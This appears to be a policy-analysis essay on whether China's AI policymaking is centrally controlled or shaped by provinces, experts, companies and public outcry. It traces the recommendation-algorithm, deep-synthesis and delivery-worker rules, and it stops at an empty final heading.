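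Zeng has written with both Jones and Hameiri, so their conclusions are less independent than the number of publications suggests. The Belt and Road is also a favourable case for their theory, because it consists of many separate projects, each of which can enrich a province or a state company. Nuclear governance is a closer parallel to superintelligence than the Belt and Road is. *Fractured China* also argues that leaders can still steer policy, especially through the Party's own structures.

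### Why vague plans might suit a strong leader

Defenders of the single-actor assumption can accept most of these facts and still treat China as a single actor, because competition among provinces may be the leadership's chosen method. Zeng says leaders keep their slogans vague on purpose. A leader who doesn't know which AI projects will succeed might sensibly announce a goal, let the provinces compete and adopt whatever works. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, whom Zeng quotes, observed that such experiments place the burden on local governments and provide "welcome scapegoats in cases of failure".

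More recent research supports a version of this reply. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. They found that the central government sets goals, while local governments mostly use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to align AI companies with those goals. The state typically holds only a minority stake in these companies and can influence their strategy through board seats and preferred shares, but private managers, often the founders, run them from day to day. Cheng and Lim show that the centre has ways of steering companies, but they did not try to measure how well those methods work.

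The provincial plans from before July 2017 are also weaker evidence than they first appear. They show that local governments took an early interest in AI, but not that the centre could not have stopped them. Some provinces may have been responding to earlier signals from Beijing. The centre launched Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing, in May 2015, nine months before Guangdong announced its programme for "intelligent manufacturing", Zeng's example of an early provincial plan. Zeng notes that the first provincial AI plans date from 2009, before almost all the central agencies' AI plans. But Ding traces central support for this kind of technology to a national science plan of 2006, so the dates do not settle which level of government moved first.

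Plans from a decade ago are weak evidence of how much control the centre has now. Zeng wrote in 2020, before Beijing's 2021 crackdown on large technology companies and before ChatGPT. Leaders might tolerate a scramble in an industry they value mainly for growth, then tighten control once they see it as a matter of national security. Jones and Hameiri rejected the objection that Xi's concentration of power had made their account out of date. The provincial plans cannot settle that dispute, because in 2017 the centre and the provinces both wanted more AI, and control is much easier to judge when the two want different things.

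### Sheehan's policy funnel

The objection about public pressure does not depend on the central leadership being weak. Sheehan accepts that no AI rule will directly contradict Xi's expressed wishes, but argues that other people largely determine what the rules contain. He describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. The rules on generative AI, which followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, show how the layers fit together.

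The top layer, real-world roots, is the events and conditions that create a need for policy and limit what regulators can do. Here the event was the sudden improvement in chatbots and the public excitement about them. The limits included China's position in AI relative to other countries and its prospects for economic growth.

Xi and Party ideology come next, and they help officials decide whether something is a problem and what sort. Xi said in a 2018 speech that China must keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but he left others to work out what that required. Chatbots were an obvious concern for a Party that wants to control information. But the Party also wants China to lead the world in AI, so its ideology did not give officials a single answer.

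The third layer is the world of ideas, where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. They have almost no room to argue about the status of Taiwan but a good deal to argue about AI regulation, perhaps because the subject is technical and new, and ministries have not spent decades defending their interests in it. One influential participant is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT whose experts have worked closely with the CAC.

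The last layer is the Party and state bureaucracies, which turn proposals into binding text. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft requiring chatbot providers to ensure that their training data and output were "true and accurate", which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Companies, scholars and officials debated the draft in public, and the final version, issued in July, was much less strict. Sheehan compares proposals to pinballs because they can move back up the funnel, as this one did. He says most of the activity on AI rules so far has been in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies.

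From this, Sheehan concludes that top leaders were not the key players in shaping China's first AI rules. One piece of evidence is that state media did not describe Xi as directing them, though they often do so in other fields. Another is that the rules lack the uncompromising quality of policies Xi has personally driven, such as the "zero Covid" lockdowns. Both points rely on the absence of signs that Xi was involved. Sheehan's stronger evidence is that particular provisions could be traced to scholars, think tanks and, in the case of delivery workers, a magazine exposé. But the origin of a provision does not show how closely the leadership examined it before letting it through.

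Sheehan's chronology gives the leadership a larger role than the conclusion might suggest. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee, a body of senior members that formally elects the Politburo, called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published its first draft rules on recommendation algorithms eight months later. According to Sheehan, the CAC had brought its own concerns to the Central Committee, which then approved them for regulation. On this account the leadership authorised the rules, but the CAC, an agency under the leadership, had helped set the agenda.

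In Sheehan's account, most of the pressure comes from experts, companies and officials. Ordinary people matter mainly when an outcry grows too large to ignore. The account also covers only rules on algorithms and AI services that the public uses. If debate narrows as a subject becomes more sensitive, leaders who take outside advice on chatbots might take much less on superintelligence, especially once they regard it as a military matter.

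### Testing whether officials respond

Research outside AI provides firmer evidence that pressure from citizens changes what Chinese officials do. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) ran an experiment on county government websites, many of which have forums for questions and complaints. They posted a request for help on 2,103 of them. The request came from a fictional man who said he and his wife had lost their jobs and could not find new ones. He had a sick mother and a child at school, and asked how to get Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households.

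Every county received the same basic letter. The researchers randomly chose which letters had an extra sentence or two, and what those sentences said. In one version, the man mentioned neighbours with the same problem and said they would work out what they could do together. In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In a third, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing Party member. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

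| Addition to the letter | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | about 31% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40% | about 26% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 36% | about 25% |

Both threats clearly made a reply more likely, and the difference between their effects was small enough to be due to chance. Claiming Party loyalty had no statistically significant effect. In the simple comparison, only the hint of collective action clearly increased public replies, which other visitors to the site could read.

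The experiment suggests that citizens can put pressure on county governments partly because higher officials have strong control over those governments. A threat to tell higher officials works only if they can punish the county. The hint of collective action may work partly in the same way, because a protest can damage a local official's chances of promotion.

The experiment has limits. Replying on a website takes a county little effort, and the researchers measured whether officials provided information, not whether anyone received money. They studied one welfare programme and the lower levels of government, so the results are weak evidence about what would lead the Politburo to change its AI policy.

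Research on censorship comes closer to showing the priorities of the state as a whole. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then checked which ones disappeared. On average, censors removed about 13 percent.

The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion, found the event that caused each, and compared the share of posts censored during the burst with the share at other times. When the event was a protest, or something else that might lead people to organise, the censored share rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in bursts about government policy and by 4 points in bursts about other news.

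Some of the heavily censored posts had nothing to do with opposition to the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many posts about it. On a local website, they also deleted posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist with a record of organising people, even though the central government supported Chen too.

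That study could not include posts that websites had blocked before publication, and the posts might have differed in ways the researchers had not noticed. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, dealt with both problems by writing the posts themselves. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 posts to 100 social media sites. Some posts concerned current collective action events, such as protests, while others concerned policies or officials. On each subject, some supported the government and others attacked it. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Attacking the government instead of supporting it made no consistent difference.

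King and colleagues argue that the leadership tolerates this criticism because it is useful. The leadership can learn from angry posts that a local official is corrupt or incompetent, and replace that official before people protest in the streets.

Other scholars disagree about what censors are trying to prevent. Tai argued in 2014 that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, according to *Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on Chinese media censorship. The findings are also old. Sheehan notes that the range of politically sensitive subjects has kept growing under Xi, so censors may now tolerate less criticism than they did in 2013. Neither study could capture what people were too frightened to write.

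### Answering complaints without sharing power

Even if these findings still hold, they do not show that China has more than one decision-maker. Chen and colleagues distinguish responsiveness, the extent to which officials do what people ask, from accountability, which requires that someone can punish officials who don't. A ruler can be responsive without being accountable to the public.

Suppose that leaving a delivery app unregulated gives a leader 3 points of economic growth, that a wave of protest would take away 20, and that regulation would prevent the protest. If the chance of protest is 10 percent, the expected loss is 2 points, so the leader leaves the app alone. A newspaper investigation then raises the chance to 30 percent. The expected loss is now 6 points, so the leader regulates. Public anger changed the policy, but the same leader made both decisions with the same preferences.

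Sheehan's account of how the party-state handles social problems is consistent with this view. It arrests people who organise unauthorised collective action, but also introduces policies to address their grievances. The resulting AI rules give citizens real protection from companies but not from the party-state. This suggests that Chinese leaders grant some of what the public wants while preventing anyone from forcing them to.

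The two objections therefore have different consequences for a race model. If the leadership is responsive but united, an analyst can keep a single Chinese player and include public anger among the outcomes it tries to avoid. If the state is divided as Zeng describes, that adjustment is not enough, because some of the state's conduct is the sum of many local decisions that no central leader made. A foreign government would also have to worry more about involuntary defection, since provincial officials might not carry out a promise made in Beijing.

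The evidence for one objection can even weaken the other. County officials respond to complaints partly because they fear their superiors, which is hard to explain if the centre has lost its authority over them. In the censorship experiment, the 100 websites differed widely in their software and methods, and government sites held back more posts for review than private ones did. Anyone who studied only a few sites would have seen a confused system with no clear purpose, but the same pattern emerged across all of them. King and colleagues suggest that the government may have encouraged the variety to promote innovation, and that vague rules can be a means of control because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. A divided administration can thus still produce a consistent national policy, although the researchers had no evidence on whether anyone at the top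 had designed it.

A responsive leadership is most likely to act as a single actor in foreign policy. King and colleagues' 2013 study counted events that stirred up nationalism as having the potential for collective action if similar feeling had led to protests before. It gave nationalism its own category partly because nationalism can limit a government's choices in foreign policy, which Chinese leaders have long reserved for themselves. A leadership that answers complaints about welfare payments but stops crowds from forming over relations with Japan or the United States would be responsive at home and still free to act as a single actor abroad.

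## Whether public complaints shaped the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

China's first two binding sets of AI rules are a good test of whether public pressure changes policy, because researchers can trace both from the first official complaint to the final text. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The rules on "deep synthesis", the regulatory term for media that AI makes or alters, grew out of worries about deepfakes and took effect in January 2023. Public outcry counted for more with deepfakes, at least in the early stages, than with recommendation algorithms, where the Party's own worries about online content came first.

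### The Party's quarrel with Toutiao

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012. The app chooses stories to match each user's interests, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform. He said its algorithm gave people what interested them, vulgar or not, and that the company did not want to teach anyone values. He also rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief.

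Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the Party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial that plainly answered Zhang, though it did not name Toutiao. It argued that editors-in-chief were more necessary than ever in an age of algorithms because they guide public opinion. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The articles blamed them for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" away from other viewpoints, and harming content creators. The last article called on the government to improve its rules.

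Regulators then penalised Toutiao's owner, ByteDance. In December 2017 the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one named after Xi's slogan "new era". In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values.

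Ordinary people shared some of these complaints. In 2016 there was an uproar when a student died after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. In March 2018 state television accused Toutiao of showing its users similar advertisements. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that the team simply added more sexual content whenever user numbers dipped. But Sheehan concludes that the main motive was political. Since 1949 the Party had largely decided which news stories got prominence, and it could hold a particular person responsible for featuring the wrong one, whereas Toutiao used software to choose which stories to feature.

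The order of events supports this reading. The first attack came within weeks of Zhang's interview and was about who should guide opinion, a question that matters more to a ruling party than to app users. Xi also set the policy's general direction in a January 2019 speech on the news media, when he called for mainstream values to steer algorithms. In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, Wan (万), a Marxist scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, describes the purpose of that instruction as leadership, management and control of public discourse.

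### From draft to final text

The CAC knows more about censorship than about machine learning, so it relies heavily on outsiders. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, which MIIT's think tank effectively leads, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A committee of the alliance wrote a voluntary pledge for companies and a set of technical requirements for news apps, which became the basis of a certificate. In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules on online content that told platforms to promote "positive" information in personalised feeds and to adjust lists of hot topics by hand.

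The Central Committee called for a dedicated regulation in December 2020, and work on one followed. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation and sometimes asks them to write parts of it. The bureau in charge sends its text to the rest of the CAC and then to other ministries before publishing it for comment. The ministries see it again before it becomes final. Companies, scholars and officials therefore have several chances to influence a rule before most citizens know it exists.

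The CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments for a month. The CAC, MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Public Security issued the final version on 31 December. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated its 35 articles in *Translation* (2022). Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending lists, and must explain algorithms that have a major influence on users' rights and interests. They may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Users may switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that companies use to profile them. Article 20 protects workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

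DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the draft already contains the off switch, the price rule and an article on workers, so the comment period cannot explain any of them. If public complaints shaped these provisions, they did so before the draft was released for comment.

Changes to the draft after its publication did not consistently favour users. The final text dropped both a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags and users' right to revise their own tags. It also only encourages companies to make their rankings more transparent, which the draft had required. But companies that failed to offer an off switch now risked a fine, and the maximum fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $16,000), still trivial for a company of ByteDance's size. A new article required companies to consider the needs of older people, but it refers to existing state provisions on services for them, so it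 may stem more from earlier policy than from public comments.

### Who wanted the off switch?

The option to turn off algorithmic recommendations looks like the clearest concession to ordinary users. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many users had long been unhappy, and even a bit scared, when apps seemed to read their minds. It presents the option as a response to many requests. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 commentary from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also calls the rules a response to an issue of "widespread concern".

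But the more immediate source of the off switch was the Personal Information Protection Law, which the national legislature passed on 20 August 2021, a week before the draft came out. The law introduced rules on automated decisions, as another commentary translated by CSIS explains. Article 24 required companies that target information or marketing automatically to offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. It also banned unreasonable price differences and gave people a right to an explanation. The CAC therefore applied several rights from the new law to recommendation algorithms. Complaints may well have shaped that law, and older consumer legislation had already responded to companies that overcharged loyal customers, but the new law is enough to explain why the CAC put these rights in its draft.

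Companies could also easily weaken the right to turn off personalised recommendations by making the switch hard to find. An IT professional who wrote a commentary on the switch had to search through the settings of several major apps to find it. The writer said that companies had strong reasons to hide it, and that regulators could instead make them ask users' permission before personalising anything.

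The rules may also have come from the wider campaign against technology companies. Goh (2021), in *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown*, reported the draft for Reuters as the latest step in that campaign. Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, interviewed Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, who saw the draft as a signal that these companies would no longer get special treatment. The campaign explains the timing better than user complaints do, since people had disliked personalised feeds for years. It explains individual provisions less well. For example, an industry analyst told the Global Times, a Party newspaper, that the requirement for human control of trending lists was partly a response to agencies that used algorithms to make their pop idols trend.

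### How the algorithm registry began

Both sets of rules require certain companies to describe their algorithms in a government filing system called the algorithm registry. The Chinese state has long used filing systems to record things like construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. The CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019.

The legal scholar Liu Deliang made the earliest known public proposal for a registry of algorithms in 2016, at a forum on the Baidu scandal. Liu argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. Sheehan identifies another possible inspiration, New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies used. An expert mentioned the directory to the CAC during consultations on the recommendation rules.

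Liu and New York both wanted to give the public more information about powerful institutions. The CAC's registry does this only to a limited extent, because the CAC publishes only a fraction of what it collects. Companies must file details of an algorithm and a security self-assessment within ten working days of launching a service. This requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the CAC justified it in its 2022 commentary by citing the national security risks of such services. Public anger over a student's death thus helped produce an idea that the regulator then used largely for its own purposes.

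### Face swaps and the Zao app

In February 2019 an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one famous actress's face with another's. It went viral immediately, and viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of the technology. He removed the clip and apologised within two days.

A subcommittee of the national legislature was then revising the civil code. In April it announced an amendment that banned using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. It said "some ministries" had raised the issue of deepfakes and wanted the code to deal with problems such as face-swapping. Two months is very fast for a change to a civil code, and the choice of example suggests that the video had some influence. But the timing helped, because legislators were already rewriting the relevant section when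 the outcry came. Officials could also have learned about deepfakes elsewhere, since state media had first mentioned them in August 2018, in an article about an American military project to detect fake videos.

Zao, an app that put users' own faces into film clips, appeared in August 2019 and within days became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Critics warned about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating it. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned using deep learning, the technique behind deepfakes, to create or spread fake news, and required conspicuous labels on false recordings made with it. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a response to the anger over Zao and were written too quickly to be precise. The CAC reposted on its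 website an analysis that praised the regulator for meeting the urgent demands of the masses.

In *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) answers journalists' questions about the rules without mentioning Zao. The official warns more generally that deepfakes could magnify existing dangers, including violations of people's rights and threats to political security and social stability. This suggests that the CAC saw the public's worry and the Party's as parts of one problem. The CAC had also commissioned the study of deepfakes early in 2019, months before Zao existed, so Zao did not draw officials' attention to the subject, though it may have made them act sooner.

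### Tencent's better word

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also owns a streaming platform, a film studio and many online games, so it stood to gain a great deal from AI-made media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all such media and unfairly stigmatised them, and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged dangers such as fraud and election interference, but it also described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare and advised governments not to rush into regulation.

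The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 referred to "deep synthesis", a term state media had never used before. The word "deepfake" appeared only in an article published alongside the rules. In 2023 Sheehan wrote that Tencent had introduced and popularised the new term. In his 2024 paper he was more cautious, writing that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it directly, or regulators may have picked it up because others were using it.

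If this was successful lobbying, it may have partly backfired by broadening the rules. Regulators had been worried mainly about face-swapping, but Tencent's report had drawn attention to many other uses. The final rules cover AI-generated or edited text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. The agencies signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and on paper they already covered chatbots.

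The rules require companies to put a digital watermark in everything their systems generate, and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names, and companies must remind anyone who edits another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. Companies must also prevent fake news, keep to the "correct political direction", and get a security assessment for tools that could produce content affecting national security or the nation's image.

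### Sorting the provisions by origin

| Provision | Likely origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of mainstream values and human control of trending lists | Party control of information | Strong: the *People's Daily* campaign and the 2019 content rules came first |
| Off switch and limits on price discrimination | Privacy and consumer law, perhaps with public complaints behind it | Strong for the law, weak for the complaints |
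| Protection for workers under scheduling algorithms | Public anger | Strong: advisers on the draft confirmed it |
| Ban on monopolistic conduct | Bargaining among agencies | Moderate: the separate article appeared when SAMR became a signatory |
| Algorithm registry | Expert proposals, adapted by the CAC to control information | Moderate: several possible models existed |
| Consent for editing faces and voices | Public anger over face-swapping | Moderate: the civil code amendment followed the video by two months |
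| Labels and the ban on AI-made fake news | Public anger and Party control of information | Moderate: Zao probably affected the timing |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Company lobbying | Moderate: the term was Tencent's, but its route into the rules is unknown |

Some provisions belong in more than one row. Users and the *People's Daily* both complained about "information cocoons", but for different reasons. Users might resent seeing the same kind of story all day, while the Party wanted everyone to see more of the stories it had chosen.

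### Did the outcry cause the rules?

The timing alone is weak evidence that public complaints shaped these rules. The CAC issued its audiovisual rules in November 2019 and its content rules in December, but online scandals in China are even more frequent than CAC regulations, so almost any rule will follow some outcry by a few months.

Testimony from people who worked on the rules is better evidence, but it exists for only one provision. Advisers on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that a magazine exposé about delivery workers, and the anger it caused, led to the rules' protections for those workers. The testimony does not cover the off switch, the price rule or anything in the deepfake rules.

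Without testimony, an analyst has to ask what would have happened if nobody had complained. China would almost certainly still have regulated recommendation algorithms, since the Party's newspaper had called for regulation and the CAC had already punished the leading company. It would probably have regulated deepfakes too, because fabricated video threatens a government that wants to control information. But the rules might have come later and looked different. Chinese law first addressed deepfakes in the civil code, as a violation of a person's right to their own likeness. A state worried only about disinformation would have had little reason to start there. This is the best evidence that public reaction influenced the content of the deepfake rules as well as their timing.

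Sheehan's two papers differ in emphasis. In 2023 he wrote that the Party had identified deepfakes as a major threat to its information environment. In 2024 he wrote that deepfakes first arose as a threat to privacy and likeness rights, though he still traced both regulations to official concern about online content. The two accounts are compatible if the public supplied the first cases and the Party already had a reason to care about them.

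Public outcry is also hard to treat as an outside force. Sheehan argues that the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion, but censorship also gives it a say in which complaints survive. Censors had little reason to suppress the anger over Zao and the face-swap video, which was aimed at a company and an individual. A similar outcry over the state's own use of facial recognition might not have lasted long enough for anyone to count it as a cause of regulation.

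The people who made these complaints also weren't asking the leadership for anything it clearly opposed. Rules on consent and price discrimination restrict companies, which the Party was trying to do in 2021 anyway. The two regulations show that complaints can help set the agenda and add provisions, but they are weak evidence on whether the public can make Chinese leaders give up something they want. They give no reason to add a second Chinese player to a model of the AI race.

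### Labels and AI companions since 2025

Regulators have since returned to many of the same problems. In November 2024, the four agencies behind the recommendation rules began a campaign against information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, algorithms that harm delivery workers, and price discrimination against regular customers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The *People's Daily* had complained about information cocoons seven years earlier.

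More detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025, requiring AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers. The official reason, according to People's Daily Online (2025), was that people had misused AI to spread disinformation and disrupt the online environment. This is close to the Party's original worry about content. From September 2026, makers of very short online dramas also had to label every episode produced with AI, according to *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

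Enforcement became much more visible in 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted accounts that used face- and voice-swapping to impersonate public figures, the same kind of misuse that had caused the outcry in 2019. It also targeted false information, violent or vulgar material and harm to children, so the totals do not show how much of the effort went into deepfakes. Local authorities took different approaches, with Beijing's telling platforms to improve their detection of banned material and Shanghai's pushing them to audit themselves. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that the CAC had sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

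The newest rules concern AI companions, which are chatbots designed for long-term emotional relationships. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI" that could impose significant new burdens on companies that make companions. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that companies had until 15 July 2026 to curb features that encourage emotional dependence. It attributes the policy both to China's tradition of censorship and to a recognition that companions can shape what people believe. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or redesigned their companion features in response to the policy.

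## Whether delivery workers changed the rules on work algorithms

Article 20 of the recommendation rules covers workers whose jobs are assigned by an algorithm, and it looks out of place among provisions on news feeds and trending lists. Advisers on the draft credited an exposé for it, "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published on 8 September 2020. The exposé described how China's two main food delivery apps, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, pushed riders to work at dangerous speeds. Chuang (2020), a blog about labour and capitalism in China, translated it into English.

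### How an app sets a deadline

By 2020 about 6 million people in China were delivering meals on electric bikes and scooters. The delivery apps' software assigned their orders, chose their routes, and set their time limits and pay.

*Renwu* took its description of the first step from a 2019 talk by Wang Shengyao, a senior algorithm expert at Meituan. When a customer orders a meal, the system looks for the nearest rider with the most direct route, and it usually gives each rider three to five orders at once. A rider with three orders has six stops. Since each meal has to be collected before it is delivered, there are 6!/2³ = 90 possible sequences. With five orders there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400, far too many for a rider to compare.

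The system also sets a time limit for each delivery. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reported that Meituan calculates four estimates and gives the rider the longest. A machine learning model produces one from order details and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One is based on city conditions such as traffic and geography, one on how long each step of a delivery usually takes, and one mainly on distance.

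Using the longest estimate helps riders only if the estimates are realistic. A system that learns from past trips also learns from riders who ran red lights, so the time limit can keep shrinking even though nobody at the company has told riders to speed. Suppose a trip takes 36 minutes within the law and 28 minutes for a rider who breaks traffic rules, and the system sets the limit at the average of recent trips. If half the riders break the rules, the limit is 32 minutes, and everyone who obeys them is late. If half of the late riders then start breaking the rules too, three quarters of all trips take 28 minutes and the limit falls to 30.

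Real systems are more complicated, but officials have acknowledged the problem. In a 2025 reply to a member of the city's legislature, *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复*, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation called it a matter of public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times.

Competition between platforms adds to the pressure on riders. A platform that promises faster meals can win customers until its rival matches the promise, after which neither has an advantage and the riders at both have less time. This resembles the logic of the race models. Restaurants also add to the pressure for speed. A former Ele.me station manager who went to work for Meituan told *Renwu* that restaurants chose between delivery stations partly by how fast their riders arrived.

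Speed also saves money. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better software let four riders do work that had needed five. In the third quarter of 2019, the company earned 0.04 yuan more per order than a year earlier and spent 0.12 yuan less. Together, those changes come to 400 million yuan over 2.5 billion orders.

A former Meituan station manager, Jin Zhuangzhuang, told *Renwu* that the longest time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A scooter averaging 15 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 12 minutes, which is less than the 22 minutes cut from the limit. Much of the cut therefore had to come out of the time for cooking, waiting at the restaurant and queueing for lifts. Riders had little control over these delays and could make up time only on the road.

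### From fieldwork to a viral article

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, began studying the delivery systems in 2017 and had contacted nearly 100 riders by the time *Renwu* interviewed her. She called their speeding and running of red lights an "inverse algorithm", a way of working that the software had forced on them. One rider complained to her that the app measured distance in a straight line, so a trip listed as five kilometres was actually seven. *Renwu* also cited Zheng Guanghuai, a sociologist in Wuhan, who argued that riders who download the app as a work tool are also downloading a system that controls them.

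The magazine's reporters spent six months on the story and interviewed about 30 riders, as well as station managers, customers and traffic police. Riders showed them directions that led against traffic, and said the app sometimes sent them through walls. Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were a minute late. A rider in Hunan worked until two in the morning during a storm, then found that his pay for the month had fallen because so many of his orders were late. None of the riders had a scooter that complied with the national speed limit of 25 kilometres an hour.

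Traffic police in Chengdu recorded 196 accidents involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. Sun told *Renwu* that shrinking time limits were the most important cause of the rise in accidents. The number of riders was also growing quickly, so accidents would probably have increased even if the limits had stayed the same. But the riders' accounts are strong evidence that the deadlines added to the danger.

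*Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house, though it has sometimes tested the limits of censorship. In March 2020 censors removed its interview with a Wuhan doctor who had shared early information about Covid-19. They left the delivery article alone, and it received more than three million views on the social media site Weibo. Bai Yansong, a well-known state television presenter, called on the platforms to treat riders as people rather than machines. Li Chang'an wrote on the state-run news site Huanqiu that algorithms had made deliveries more efficient and raised couriers' incomes, but that the government, companies and unions all needed to consider how to protect workers.

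The companies responded within about a day. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexible time and said it would extend time limits or stop taking orders in bad weather. Ele.me announced a button for customers willing to wait longer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash over risky conditions*. Critics said Ele.me was passing its responsibility on to customers, and riders pointed out that Meituan had not fixed its directions.

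### What the government asked for

The government responded ten months later. On 7 July 2021 the State Council said that companies must not set performance targets that harmed workers' health and safety, and that platforms should listen to workers' representatives when writing the algorithms that assign orders. Eight central bodies, including the official trade union federation, issued guidance on platform work later that month.

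On 26 July seven agencies, led by SAMR and including the CAC, published ten points on food delivery, which are translated in Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*. Under the first point, riders doing a normal amount of work should earn at least the local minimum wage. Under the second, platforms should relax delivery deadlines and judge riders not by the "strictest algorithm" but by a method whose Chinese name means roughly "algorithms take the middle". *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du 2022) translates this as a "moderate algorithm". The guidance does not define the middle or set a minimum time for any distance, so a platform could formally comply by extending its deadlines by a minute.

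Investors still expected the guidance to be expensive. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in two days, although the wider campaign against technology companies also contributed.

The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms a month later. Article 20 of the final version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays. The companies must also improve the algorithms that allocate orders and determine pay, working time and rewards.

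Article 20 is weaker than some of the provisions around it. Regulators can fine a company under the rules for failing to offer users an off switch, but for a breach of Article 20 they can only apply other laws and regulations. Labour law is the obvious one, but it gives many riders little help because they have no employment contract with the platform. Caixin (2020) reported that Meituan and Ele.me had stopped building their own workforces in 2017 and turned to outside companies, which manage the riders and take a cut. This arrangement reduced the platforms' legal liability.

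The rules made the companies describe their dispatch systems in the algorithm registry. Meituan states in its public entry that it uses the longest of four delivery-time estimates. Ele.me states that it does not use the minimum delivery time, and explains how riders can ask for more time in difficult conditions. These entries are weak evidence that Article 20 changed anything, because Meituan had already described its four estimates in September 2021, almost six months before the rules took effect. It did not make clear then whether the method was new or whether it was disclosing an existing one.

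### Did the article cause the rules?

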